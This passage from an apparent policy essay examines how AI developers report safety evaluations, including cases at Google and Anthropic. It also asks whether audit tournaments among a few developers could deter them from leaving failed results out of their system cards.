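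A case at Google is harder to interpret. On 12 February 2026, the company released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the model it was supposedly based on. Google's framework calls for new safety evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released a new model with its own report. Gallagher thinks users had probably been using the new model since the update. Pressure to launch quickly would explain the order of events, but so would poor coordination between the people who release models and those who write the reports.

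In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down though no rule required it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

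So a leading developer can slow down despite competition. But Anthropic chose when to do so and can change its mind, whereas the old policy could have forced a pause at the worst moment. The delay is also weak evidence of how Anthropic would report a failed test just before a launch. If a rule made every developer wait after failing a test, a developer would lose less by admitting a failure, because a rival could use the time to get ahead only if its own model had passed.

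### Are three or four developers enough for a tournament?

Goeschl and colleagues found that a tournament can work with only three participants. But they put people into new groups every round, so nobody met the same rival twice. The leading AI developers will face one another every year, which gives them a chance to collude.

Suppose a state audits one of three developers, and each has left one bad result out of its system card. Each has about a one-in-three chance of being audited, and that chance stays the same if each leaves out three. All three could therefore disclose less without making an audit more likely for any of them, although the fine might be larger. They wouldn't need a secret agreement, because each could match what the others publish. Cason and colleagues' fixed groups of five students did not drift in this direction over 25 rounds, which is encouraging, but AI developers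 know far more about one another than the students did.

A tournament also gives developers little incentive to comply if one of them is always much worse than the rest. That developer would expect an audit whatever it did, and the others would expect none. A state could limit this problem by choosing some audits at random.

The state would also need its own estimate of what each report should contain. If it ranked developers only by how much bad news they published, it might send the auditor to the one with the safest model. It could instead run the same tests on every released model and look for the largest gaps between its results and the system cards. The estimates would not have to be very accurate, since the tournament in the experiment worked with errors of up to 17 units. But if the errors doubled, an extra unit of honest reporting would reduce the chance of an audit by only half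 as much. Tests of released models would reveal little about a developer's internal ones.

With three or four developers, a tournament is worth trying alongside ordinary audits, but relying on it alone would be risky. In Illinois, every large developer will be audited each year, so a tournament could not be used to choose who is audited, only to choose which developers get a second team to check the auditor's work, for example, or which audits include repeated tests and staff interviews. The European AI Office, which has no yearly audits and few enforcement staff, could use a tournament to choose which models to evaluate itself.
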